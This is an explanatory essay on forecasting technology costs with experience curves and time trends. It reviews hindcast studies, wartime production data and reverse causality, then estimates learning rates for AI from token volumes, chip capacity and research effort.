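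The central forecast is a median, so the cost is as likely to end up above it as below. The average cost is higher, because a cost can rise by more dollars than it can fall. With a standard deviation of 0.66, the average is about 24% above the median, or $2.27 for the invented product. The average is the right figure for adding up expected spending.

### How uneven output helps

For an experience curve, the uncertain quantity is the exponent b, and its error matters in proportion to the growth in output still to come. Lafond and colleagues derive

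variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + F²/S)

where F is the total growth in log cumulative output over the forecast period, and S is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the past data. If output grows at the same constant rate r in both periods, F is rτ and S is mr², so F²/S becomes τ²/m and the formula is the same as for the time trend.

For a given total growth, S is smallest when every year's growth is the same. If the invented product's five doublings were instead spread over the years as 0.25, 2, 0.5, 2 and 0.25, S would be 68% larger, F²/S would drop from 1.8 to 1.07, and with K unchanged the standard deviation would fall from 0.66 to 0.61. Years of very different growth provide more information about how cost responds to output than years of equal growth do.

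More importantly, the forecaster can now compare the two rules. With the costs in the table and this uneven output, the learning rate is 35%, and the noise is 0.16 for the experience curve and 0.30 for the time trend. The experience curve fits better because the cost fell most in the years when output grew most, which a time trend cannot explain. The wartime production that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied was useful for the same reason.

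Such a pattern still does not prove that experience lowered the cost. A fall in cost can itself raise output, because people buy more when prices drop. *Bending the learning curve* warns that this reverse causality and factors missing from the regression can both bias learning rates. If cheaper materials cut the price and sales jumped as a result, the estimated effect of experience would include a saving that came from the materials.

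Faster growth in future output widens the range. If the invented product had its original steady history but went through six doublings in the next three years instead of three, F would double and F²/S would quadruple to 7.2. The standard deviation would be 0.96, a factor of 2.6 either way. Planning more production lowers the forecast cost, but it also means extrapolating the curve much further beyond the data.

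### Mistakes with past data

The most common problem is having too few data points. With m changes between points, the average squared error, measured relative to the estimated K, is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what the formula implies. That factor is 2 for five changes and 3 for four. With three changes, the average is not finite, and the steepest of Epoch AI's price trends rested on only four models, which give three changes.

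Collecting prices more often does not make up for a short history. Sixty monthly price changes over five years give the same formula for the forecast error three years ahead as five yearly changes, because the trend depends only on the first and last prices. Monthly data do give a better estimate of K if the monthly shocks are independent.

Errors in cumulative output are subtler, because production usually begins before the records do. Suppose manufacturers had made 300 units of the invented product before the first 100 in the table. Cumulative output would then run from 400 to 3,500, and the same costs would imply a learning rate of 52% instead of 39%. If yearly output kept doubling, the forecast cost three years ahead would be $0.99 instead of $1.83. Counting the 300 earlier units would nearly halve the forecast, although they would be only about 1% of all units made by then.

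Lafond and colleagues estimate output from before their records begin by assuming that production had always grown at the rate g seen in the data. Earlier output then adds up to Q/g, where Q is output in the first recorded year. If Q is 100 units, earlier output is 100 units when production doubles every year, but 10,000 when it grows 1% a year. For slow-growing products, this estimate can be much larger than the recorded output. Their milk series, which tracks performance instead of cost, has an exponent of 2.59, or a learning rate of 83%. At the growth rate they estimate, cumulative milk output takes about a century to double, so this learning rate isn't very informative about milk. Lafond and colleagues describe their way of estimating early output as largely untested.

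Some forecasters have only sales revenue and divide it by price to estimate output. Any error in the price then enters both sides of the regression. If one year's price is 10% too high, that year's estimated output is about 9% too low, and the error can look like learning in the fit.

The forecast also depends on whose output counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane, use different materials and largely separate supply chains. If manufacturers build only alkaline machines, the forecast cost of the membrane type still falls when both types share one curve, but stays the same when each has its own. Trade barriers might split each type again, into Chinese and Western curves. Atouife and Jenkins advise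 running several versions, because the data for a young technology are not enough to show which is right. They also vary the learning rate from 15% to 25%.

### Forecasting output first

A cost forecast for a given date also needs a forecast of output, and the error formula leaves out the uncertainty in that output forecast. Lafond and colleagues test their method on past data using the actual later output, which a forecaster would not know. Way and colleagues say they forecast costs only for given levels of deployment, not deployment itself, and they calculate the cost of the energy system under three scenarios.

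To get a single range for cost on a given date, a forecaster can add the uncertainty about output. If log cumulative output on that date has a standard deviation of s, it adds roughly b²s² to the variance of log cost, provided the errors are independent. If the invented product's output in three years is uncertain by a factor of 1.65 either way, s is 0.5, and the standard deviation of log cost rises from 0.66 to 0.75. A forecast based on a time trend doesn't need this step because it doesn't depend on output.

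Forecasts of output can be very uncertain. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) uses the growth of 120 earlier technologies to forecast the energy that solar panels will supply in 2050. The median is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, and the 90% range runs from 13 to 470, a 36-fold spread. If cumulative output varied as much, the exponent of 0.38 for solar panels would imply a nearly fourfold difference in cost. The real difference would be somewhat smaller, because past output is the same in every case.

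Output forecasts can also be biased. New technologies often follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Wagenvoort finds that the usual ways of fitting such a curve tend to underestimate its final level, sometimes even when 30% of the growth has already happened. An experience curve that uses such a forecast will predict costs that are too high. Forecasts based on announced plans can instead overestimate output. Atouife and Jenkins report that, as of 2024, companies had announced electrolyser projects with a total capacity of 520 gigawatts, but had made final investment decisions on only 20 gigawatts.

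## How well both rules predicted earlier technologies

Experience curves and time trends have forecast the cost of manufactured goods about equally well in hindcasts, which fit each rule to the data up to some past year and compare its forecasts with what happened next. A rule that does well in these tests is good enough for forecasting next decade's price if an industry carries on as before, but its success does not show that making more units lowers their cost, which a government needs to know before paying for extra production.

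### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the broadest comparison in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected yearly cost and output figures for 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy, covering 10 to 39 years each, and used them to test six formulas.

| Formula | What it predicts cost from |
|---|---|
| Experience curve | Cumulative output |
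| Lagged experience curve | Cumulative output one year earlier |
| Time trend | The date |
| Goddard's | Output in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's | Cumulative output and output in the current year |
| Nordhaus's | Cumulative output and the date |

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (Nagy et al., 2013) fitted each formula to a technology's costs up to a given year, forecast its costs in later years, and recorded the error in the logarithm of cost. It repeated this for every technology and every possible starting year. It fitted the formulas to the level of cost rather than to its yearly changes.

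The experience curve predicted best, by a small margin. Its errors grew slightly more slowly with the forecast horizon than the time trend's, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula, which uses only the scale of production, did worse over short horizons. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's did worse over long ones, probably because its extra parameter fitted noise. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but made such large and erratic forecast errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. With a few decades of yearly data, putting both cumulative output and time into one regression made forecasts worse.

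For all five remaining formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself accelerates. If its square root rises from 0.30 to 0.55 over ten years, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.30. Nagy and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a time trend to data from 1977 to 2009 on electricity from home solar panels. They forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five. These ranges show the expected size of the error, not a 95% range, so an outcome outside them would not be unusual.

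Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### Testing the error bars

A forecaster also needs to know how large the error is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond tested whether this can be estimated for time trends, using data on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes in cost, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility so they could pool steady products such as milk with erratic ones such as computer memory.

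The pooled forecast errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the error formula predicts when it allows for persistent shocks. Without that allowance, the formula predicted errors about half as large as those observed. Errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased the data used for each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, so older data still helped. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

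They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The yearly noise in log cost was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A product whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year would typically have noise of about 0.10, and one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year would have noise of about 0.40.

Lafond and colleagues then tested both rules on 51 of these products. The experience curve did only slightly better, even though they supplied it with the output that producers later achieved. Its advantage came mainly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts. When one rule forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Cumulative output had grown so steadily for most of these products that the two rules gave nearly the same forecasts, as Sahal's result implies.

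These tests overstate how well both rules predict, because they cover technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. The 13 include crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, the last of which became about 14% more expensive each year. Someone forecasting a new technology does not yet know whether its cost will fall.

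A long record of falling costs does not guarantee that they will keep falling. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990, in part because of pollution controls. A time trend or an experience curve fitted in 1970 would have wrongly predicted falling costs for the next twenty years.

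### Why Alberth found a clear winner

*Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (Alberth, 2008) conflicts with these results. It found forecasts based on cumulative output "vastly superior" to forecasts based on time. An earlier version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), describes the design for the experience curve, which differs from the others in several ways.

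| | Nagy and colleagues | Lafond and colleagues | Alberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 62 | 51 | 12 |
| Data behind each forecast | All earlier years | Latest five yearly changes | All earlier years, starting from two |
| Horizon | Years | Years, up to 20 | Doublings of output, up to six |
| How they pooled errors | Statistical model of the errors | Divided by each product's volatility | Logarithmic errors, undivided |
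| Better rule | Experience curve, slightly | Experience curve, slightly | Experience curve, by far |

The choice of technologies is a more likely reason for the different results than the fitting method. Alberth chose products that were still growing and had at least three doublings of output to forecast, except for nuclear plants. Judging by the growth rates that Lafond and colleagues report, only about 19 of their 51 products grew that much. Fast growth is rarely steady for long, and the two rules give different forecasts only when the growth rate changes. Fitting levels instead of changes can't explain the different results, because Nagy and colleagues also fitted levels.

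Alberth's forecasts also began early in each product's life, when growth in cumulative output slows most sharply. Suppose a new factory makes one unit a year. Its cumulative output doubles in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. If cost follows an experience curve with a 20% learning rate, it falls 20% in the second year. A time trend fitted to the first two years' costs would forecast a 20% fall every year, putting the eighth year's cost at 21% of the first year's, when it would actually be 51%. Lafond and colleagues add an estimate of earlier output to each series, which removes much of this slowing and brings the two rules' forecasts closer together.

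The pooling may matter too, because a few products with fast, erratic price changes, such as computer memory and laser diodes, can dominate the average if the errors aren't divided by volatility. None of these researchers tested which difference mattered most, so this explanation is an inference from their study designs. If it is right, the experience curve has a real advantage for young products whose growth is slowing, but very little for mature ones.

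The curve's forecasts were not always useful, even for favourable technologies. In the 2007 version, the logarithmic errors centred on zero up to six doublings ahead, though only four technologies had data that far. For gas-fired power plants, forecasts two doublings ahead, or eight to nine years, ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it. These errors were large relative to the 22% fall in the cost of electricity from these plants over the whole 16-year record.

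### Solar panels and expert forecasts

Forecasters have tested their methods on solar panels more than on most products. Panels cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, but the price fell unevenly. Alberth, using prices up to 2003, found that the learning rate was declining but could not tell whether the change was permanent or temporary. Giving more weight to recent prices tracked the slowdown better, but across all 12 technologies it made forecast errors more widely spread, though less biased. Nagy and colleagues, using data up to 2009, noted that costs had risen in recent years because materials had become more expensive.

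The interruption in the 2000s was temporary, and by 2013 the average fall in price since 1980 was again about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond extended that rate to 2030, which gave a median forecast of about 15 cents per watt. They also gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be above its 2013 level. The chance was that high because the interruption had raised their estimate of the noise.

*A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* warns that applying the rate of decline in solar panel costs to the whole system would probably give a wrong prediction, because panels now make up a much smaller share of the total cost than they did.

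Expert forecasts of energy costs have often been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. In a 2004 review quoted by Alberth, Schaeffer wrote that engineering studies of solar power had "always been far too optimistic". Schaeffer thought some early experience-curve forecasts were just as bad, but found that they improved as the price record grew longer. Both kinds of forecast also assumed growth in output, sometimes as high as 50% a year, that did not happen.

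Experts may also be overconfident. Farmer and Lafond compared their solar forecast with surveys in which experts gave probabilities for future costs. Individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with the model's range for panels alone. In another survey, the probabilities experts gave for panels costing less than $0.30 per watt in 2030 were broadly similar to the model's. These comparisons are rough because the surveys asked about particular panel types or about electricity.

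This does not mean that forecasters should ignore experts. An experience curve would not have corrected the nuclear forecasts, because nuclear costs rose. Experts also know things that a price series does not contain. Those in the solar industry correctly expected the price rise of the 2000s to be short-lived. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods side by side.

### Whether output lowers cost

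The argument that production experience causes costs to fall starts with the factory-floor learning that Wright and Arrow described. Laboratory studies show the same improvement in tasks such as rolling cigars, where practice is clearly the cause. If the same holds for whole industries, a government can buy a product while it is expensive and lower its cost until it can compete. Many countries have used this argument to justify supporting new industries.

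One objection is reverse causality, since lower prices also raise output. The economist William Nordhaus set out the problem in 2014 in a model that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe. Suppose that log cost falls each year by an amount f, which has two parts: a, from causes unrelated to output, and b times the growth in output. Output growth q also has two parts: d, from causes unrelated to price, and ε times the fall in cost, where ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price:

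f = a + b·q

q = d + ε·f

A forecaster who fits an experience curve under steady growth gets the exponent f/q. Solving the two equations gives

f/q = (a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so the true exponent b is 0. Suppose also that cost falls by 0.05 a year for other reasons (a), demand grows by 0.05 a year at constant prices (d), and the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.5. Output then grows by 0.125 a year, so the fitted exponent is 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24% even though the true rate is zero. If b is instead 0.2, the true learning rate is 13% but the fitted rate is 28%.

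If a is zero, so that experience is the only cause of falling costs, the formula gives a fitted exponent equal to b, however strongly buyers respond to price. Price-sensitive buyers therefore mislead the forecaster only when something else is also lowering costs. That is usually the case, because new materials, better machines and discoveries in other industries lower a factory's costs without any effort on its part.

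Research is another possible link between output and cost. In a 2000 study of a large specialty chemicals maker, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that cost and production experience were most closely linked for products whose manufacturing process the company had researched. They argued that firms do more of this research on products they expect to make in large amounts, because a one-cent saving per unit is worth more on a million units than on a thousand. If they are right, a government could lower costs by promising large future purchases, but buying a stockpile and then stopping might not lower them.

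Other researchers found technologies improving without the growth in experience that experience curves depend on. Funk and Magee documented large improvements in technologies before commercial production began, when cumulative output was close to zero. Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. The first finding is hard to explain by learning in the factory, but most experience curves leave out the period before commercial production. The second is weaker evidence because the 2016 study measured experience by patents per year, which can level off while factories keep producing more.

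### The wartime test

To separate these causes, a researcher needs output that changes for reasons unrelated to cost. American military orders in the Second World War nearly meet this condition. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory", so ε in the equations above is close to zero. Output was also uneven enough for a researcher to distinguish the effect of experience from the time trend.

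Using three sets of data, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer regressed the change in log cost on a constant and the change in log cumulative output. The constant estimates the time trend, and the slope estimates the effect of experience.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost fall due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
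| Unit cost of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

In each set, ignoring the time trend makes learning look faster than it was. Once experience and time are accounted for, monthly output had almost no effect on cost, which suggests that the savings did not come simply from running factories at a larger scale.

The three estimates are not equally reliable. The labour figures stayed much the same under other statistical methods. The unit-cost figures rest on only two observations per product, one early and one late. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each branch had its own time trend, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The shares also depend on how many units factories had made before the war. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried a wide range of assumptions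 and concluded that the time trend could account for at most about 70% of the fall.

The time trend may depend partly on output. In the labour data, it is a fall of about 23% a year, much faster than general technical progress. Some of that fall probably came from labour-saving machinery, which factories would not have installed so quickly without the war orders. If so, the orders lowered costs by more than the share attributed to experience.

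Unlike most peacetime factories, wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, and the government later renegotiated their contracts to match actual costs, which weakened their incentive to cut costs. The effect varied so much between products that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer advise checking a product's own history before subsidising it.

### When someone changes output on purpose

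An experience curve does not need to be causal to forecast well. Suppose half of a product's fall in cost comes from experience and half from other causes, roughly as in the war, and its output has always grown steadily. A forecaster who fits an experience curve finds a learning rate of 20%. As long as growth stays steady, each doubling of output takes the same time as before and comes with the same progress from other causes. The forecast will be right, even though the 20% includes progress that experience didn't cause.

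If a government bought enough of the product to double cumulative output within a few months, the experience curve would predict a 20% fall in cost. The actual fall would be about 11%, because the other causes of falling costs would have had almost no time to work. A time trend would predict almost no fall, underestimating it by about as much as the experience curve overestimated it.

Hindcasts rarely test whether deliberately raising output would lower costs, because nobody had done so in most of the past data. Using producers' actual later output in the experience curve does not help, because that output grew for the usual reasons, alongside the other usual causes of falling costs. The near-tie between the two rules is therefore weak evidence of how a subsidy would affect costs.

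Estimating the cost of such a subsidy is harder still, even if experience alone makes costs fall. Suppose a product costs four times as much as its competitor. With a learning rate of 20%, cumulative output must grow 74-fold before the two cost the same, compared with 48-fold at 22% and 127-fold at 18%. Alberth checked such forecasts for Brazilian ethanol, a motor fuel that eventually became as cheap as petrol. Buyers had paid about 70% of the total extra cost before the experience curve could predict that total to within a factor of ten.

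## Applying an experience curve to AI

An experience curve for AI could measure experience by total tokens served, chips made, or research effort. All three have grown quickly in recent years but at different rates, so the same fall in price implies a different learning rate for each. Research effort is a better candidate than tokens served. Tokens are a natural first choice because they are what companies sell, but there is little evidence that serving them lowers their cost.

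### If tokens grow tenfold a year

Suppose the total number of tokens ever served grows 10-fold in a year, which is 3.32 doublings. Let D be the fall in the natural logarithm of price over that year, and G the growth in the logarithm of cumulative tokens. Then b = D/G, and

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−D/G)

With 10-fold annual growth, G is 2.30. Roodman and Bye find that the average price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year, so D is 2.56, b is 1.11 and the learning rate is 54%. Zhang and colleagues find that the quality-adjusted price falls 71% a year, which gives a learning rate of 31%. In the first version of Zhu's paper, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.73 a year, which gives 20%. Zhu's current estimate is 0.51, which gives 14%.

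Whether the 20% figure matches Wright's aircraft curve depends entirely on which price series the forecaster picks, so the match alone doesn't show that AI follows the same curve.

### How fast tokens have grown

The 10-fold figure is a round number, and companies' own reports vary widely around it. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company's monthly volume across all its products was over 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion one year earlier and 9.7 trillion two years earlier.

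These are monthly volumes, and an experience curve needs the running total. If volume grew at a steady percentage rate between the reported dates, Google processed about 1.4 quadrillion tokens in the year to May 2025 and about 17 quadrillion in the year after. Extending the first year's growth backwards adds only 0.03 quadrillion for everything before May 2024. On these estimates, the cumulative total grew 13-fold in the latest year, from about 1.5 to 18.7 quadrillion, while monthly volume grew 6.7-fold. The total grew faster because volume had risen steeply the year before, so by May 2025 Google had processed only about three months' worth of tokens at that month's rate. Using the growth in monthly volume instead would wrongly raise the learning rate for the 13-fold price fall from 50% to 61%.

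Sales to developers have grown more slowly. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's own models processed 7 billion tokens a minute through its APIs, which let other companies' software call a model, in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later, about a 4.6-fold rise. OpenAI's API processed about 300 million tokens a minute in 2023, according to a keynote transcript on Coconote, and OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion in October 2025. That is a 20-fold rise in almost two years, or about 4.5-fold a year. If such growth has been steady, the cumulative total grows at the same rate.

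Resellers have seen much faster growth. OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025 and 3.13 quadrillion in the following year, so its cumulative total grew almost 26-fold in that second year, assuming earlier volume was negligible. Daily volume in China reached about 140 trillion tokens by March 2026, roughly a thousand times the level of early 2024, according to the position paper *Position* (2026).

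The table repeats the calculation with three of these measured rates beside the round number.

| Yearly fall in price | Google's APIs, 4.6-fold | Round number, 10-fold | All of Google, 13-fold | OpenRouter, 26-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (fixed performance) | 69% | 54% | 50% | 42% |
| 71% (quality-adjusted, weighted by use) | 43% | 31% | 29% | 23% |
| 73 log points (Zhu, first version) | 28% | 20% | 18% | 14% |
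| 51 log points (Zhu, current version) | 21% | 14% | 13% | 10% |

None of these counts covers the whole industry, because that would require adding up all companies. Google's total also covers its own products, and API traffic made up only about a quarter of it in May 2026.

A token is also a poor unit of experience. On OpenRouter in October, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79% of the tokens but 21% of the requests. Much of the agents' volume is repetition, because they resend the same text at every step. A provider probably doesn't learn a hundred times as much from processing the same file a hundred times, but doing so adds a hundred times as many tokens to the cumulative total.

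### What the spread means

The learning rates in the table range from 10% to 69%. Those for aircraft, Liberty ships and solar panels range from 12% to 28%. For AI, the quality-adjusted prices give rates in or near that range in most columns, while the fixed-performance price gives rates well above it in every column.

The high rates could mean that AI companies learn far faster than factories do, or that most of the price fall has other causes. Under steady growth, the calculation cannot distinguish these explanations, but a forecaster can work out how much of the fall an ordinary learning rate would explain. At a 20% learning rate, a 10-fold annual rise in cumulative tokens lowers cost by 52% a year, or 0.74 in the natural logarithm. On this scale, that is 29% of the 13-fold fall, 60% of the 71% fall and all of the 73-log-point fall. It is also more than Zhu's current estimate.

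The choice of token series does not matter if the forecaster uses the same series throughout, since every cell in a row reproduces the same past price. But combining a learning rate from one calculation with a growth rate from another can make the forecast very wrong. The 69% learning rate in the table was calculated for tokens that grow 4.6-fold a year. If a forecaster applies it to a market where tokens grow 26-fold a year, the predicted price falls about 230-fold in a year, whereas the price used to calculate that rate fell 13-fold.

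Google's yearly figures give only two changes between points, too few so far to estimate error bars. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index did not fall between January and July 2026, while over roughly the same months Google's API traffic doubled, from just over 10 billion tokens a minute to 22 billion. If prices followed an experience curve in tokens, the index should have fallen. Seven months of posted prices is weak evidence against the curve, though, because a company can learn to serve tokens more cheaply and keep the saving for a while.

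Lower prices also lead people to use more tokens. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) estimates that businesses on Ramp use 4.3% more tokens when the price falls 1%. Their token use grew 11.1-fold while the price fell 43%. In natural logarithms, these are changes of 2.41 and 0.56, and the estimate is the first divided by the second. Dividing 0.56 by 2.41 instead gives an experience-curve exponent of 0.23, which is a learning rate of 15%. Tunguz's estimate is right only if token use would not have grown at constant prices, and the learning rate is right only if the price would not have fallen without the extra tokens. I doubt that either condition holds, since people also use more tokens when models get better.

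Tunguz's inputs are also shaky. Spending on Ramp grew 4.7-fold while volume grew 11.1-fold, which implies that the price fell 58%. That decline gives an elasticity of 2.8 and a learning rate of 22%.

### Counting chips

Chips are a more conventional product, and the experience curve for them should apply to the cost of computation. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Hardware price-performance, the computation a dollar buys, has improved about 1.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses. Together these give a learning rate of 18%:

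1 − 2^(−0.26/0.92) = 0.18

That is close to the rate for aircraft, but the comparison is loose. The unit here is an operation per second rather than a chip. Boeing kept building nearly the same B-17, whereas chip designers replace the product every generation. Pichai reports that Google's eighth-generation training chip has nearly three times the raw computing power of the one before it. Most of such a gain comes from new designs, which a company could in principle develop without having made many of the old chips. The 1.3-fold figure may also be too low for inference because it is based on raw speed. Bogaart and colleagues note that chips can improve at inference by much more than their raw speed suggests.

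Prices have recently risen, however. Tunguz reports that rents for AI chips at specialist cloud companies rose 48% over the past year, and that CoreWeave, one of the largest, raised its prices 30% to 50% when leases came up for renewal. An experience curve cannot fit a price that rises while output grows. Scarcity is the likely explanation. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google was still short of computing capacity in July. In a shortage, rents depend more on what customers will pay than on what the chips cost to make, so a curve fitted to rents reflects the state of the market.

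Chip capacity is also a poor measure of experience for tokens. Comparing the 13-fold fall in the price of performance with the 2.5-fold growth in capacity gives a learning rate of 86%. This is close to the 83% that Lafond and colleagues' data give for milk, probably because in both cases the measure of experience grew slowly while something else improved. Hardware gets cheaper by 1.3-fold a year, which accounts for about a tenth of the 13-fold fall, measured in logarithms. The rest has to come from how companies use the chips.

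### What companies could learn by serving models

The case for measuring experience in tokens depends on gains that a company makes because it serves customers. The first place to look for these gains is software that gets more output from the same chip.

*Position* collects energy measurements for a model of about 65 billion parameters on Nvidia's H100 chip. In the standard setup, each token takes about 3.5 joules. Quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, alone reduces this to about 1.2 joules. Compressing the key-value cache, which holds the model's record of the text so far, alone reduces it to about 1.1 joules. Using both might reduce it to 0.35 joules, though nobody measured that combination. The measurements come from separate studies with different software and workloads, so the threefold gains are rough.

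These gains are large, but they do not look like learning by serving. Researchers published both methods, and a company that had never sold a token could adopt either. This kind of cache compression is part of a model's design, so a developer has to build it in before training. DeepSeek went further with its V4 model, which it reports needs about 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek's engineers may have learned from serving earlier models which costs mattered most. But the improvement reached users through a new model, and rival developers can read the technical report.

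Keeping chips busy depends more directly on serving. *Position* gives an observed range of 0.3 to 0.7 for utilisation, the share of a system's possible output that it delivers. Moving from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the cost per token by a factor of 2.3. Providers raise utilisation partly by grouping many customers' requests into one batch, which is easier with more customers. This is an economy of scale, so the saving disappears if the traffic does. A system already at 0.7 can cut its cost per token by at most another 30% this way.

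Caching is the strongest example of learning from use. Agents on OpenRouter average 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for people, and reread their earlier work on most turns. Throughout 2026, providers worked to keep more of that text in the cache. They could hardly have known how much agents would reread until people ran them in large numbers. But even in this case, providers learned from a new kind of traffic and would not have learned the same thing from ten times as much chat.

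Pichai said in July that the cost of a response in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google's search engine, had reached its lowest level since launch, and he credited engineering and hardware. AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by then. This is consistent with an experience curve, but Pichai gave no figure for the saving, and cost could also have fallen with time rather than with use.

The other hint concerns data from users. Google's engineers used Gemini 3.5 Flash internally, and Pichai described the result as a "powerful feedback loop" that helped improve the model. Their developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May, which is still only about 3% of Google's total volume. If the feedback that improves a model comes mainly from traffic like this, whose users can also change the model, then the total number of tokens served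 is the wrong measure of experience, because Google learned little from the other 97%.

### Progress before anyone served many tokens

These gains are best judged against how fast AI became more efficient before companies served models to the public on a large scale. Tadepalli collects estimates that allow a rough comparison. In one, covering 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a fall of 99 log points a year. In another, the compute needed to classify images at a given accuracy halved every nine months, or 92 log points a year.

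The inference price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond with open-weight models has recently fallen by 117 log points a year, not counting the effect of cheaper hardware.

Most of the 2012–2023 period came before the rise of ChatGPT, so efficiency improved nearly as fast when companies served few tokens as it has since they began serving quadrillions. If serving were the main cause, efficiency should have improved much faster after deployment grew. However, the older figures concern training or image classification, while the newer one concerns inference. The inference estimate also has a wide 90% interval, from 43 to 191 log points a year, so progress may have sped up somewhat.

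Funk and Magee found this pattern in other technologies, which improved a great deal before commercial production began. In AI, the work before deployment was research, so cumulative research is the obvious quantity to try on the horizontal axis.

### Research as the horizontal axis

Economists who study growth already have an equation linking research to technology. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, uses it in this form:

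dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology and R is the amount of research done per year. The constant δ sets the units. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them do the same work. The exponent β is positive and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances.

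To see the experience curve inside this equation, multiply both sides by β·A^(β−1). The powers of A on the right cancel:

β·A^(β−1)·dA/dt = βδ·R^λ

By the chain rule, the left side is the rate of change of A^β. Adding up both sides from the start of the record to today gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ·∫R^λ dt

The integral is cumulative research with duplication removed, so A^β rises linearly with it. The term A₀^β stands for the research done before the record starts, and it matters in the same way as the units a factory made before anyone began counting.

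Call the whole research total S, including that earlier part, so that A^β is proportional to S. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency, the useful work an AI system gets from one unit of compute, grows as A^η. The compute needed for a fixed task is the inverse of efficiency, so

compute per task = constant × S^(−η/β)

This is Wright's formula, c = a·x^(−b), with cumulative research in place of cumulative output and η/β in place of b. If β is 2 and η is 1, for example, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the compute per task by 29%, and each quadrupling halves it.

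The curve gives an amount of compute, which a forecaster must multiply by the price of compute to get a cost. It also describes a different kind of experience from Wright's, because factory workers get better at a task by repeating it, whereas researchers can discover each idea only once and the next one takes more effort to find.

### Tadepalli's estimate

Tadepalli defines the efficiency returns as r = λη/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. If both have grown at steady rates, r is just one growth rate divided by the other:

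r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The numerator, the yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency, is a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate from inference prices, 1.17, gets half the weight. The other three get a sixth each: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image classifiers, and 0.09, which covers only training improvements that work equally well at any scale.

The denominator is the growth in research staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, about 2.4-fold a year. A simulation drew each input 200,000 times from a range of plausible values and gave a 95% interval for r of 0.45 to 2.52. In factory terms, r = 1.07 is a learning rate of 52%, with an interval from 27% to 83%.

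The central estimate of r is almost exactly 1, and small changes in the inputs move it above or below 1. Using the inference estimate alone gives 1.36. Counting the compute that companies spend on research experiments raises input growth to about 1.15 a year and lowers r to 0.80. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown only about 23% a year, and using that growth rate as the denominator would give an r of 4.4. Tadepalli prefers to count only staff at the leading companies. Atouife and Jenkins faced a similar choice with electrolysers, where the forecast depended on whose output counted as experience.

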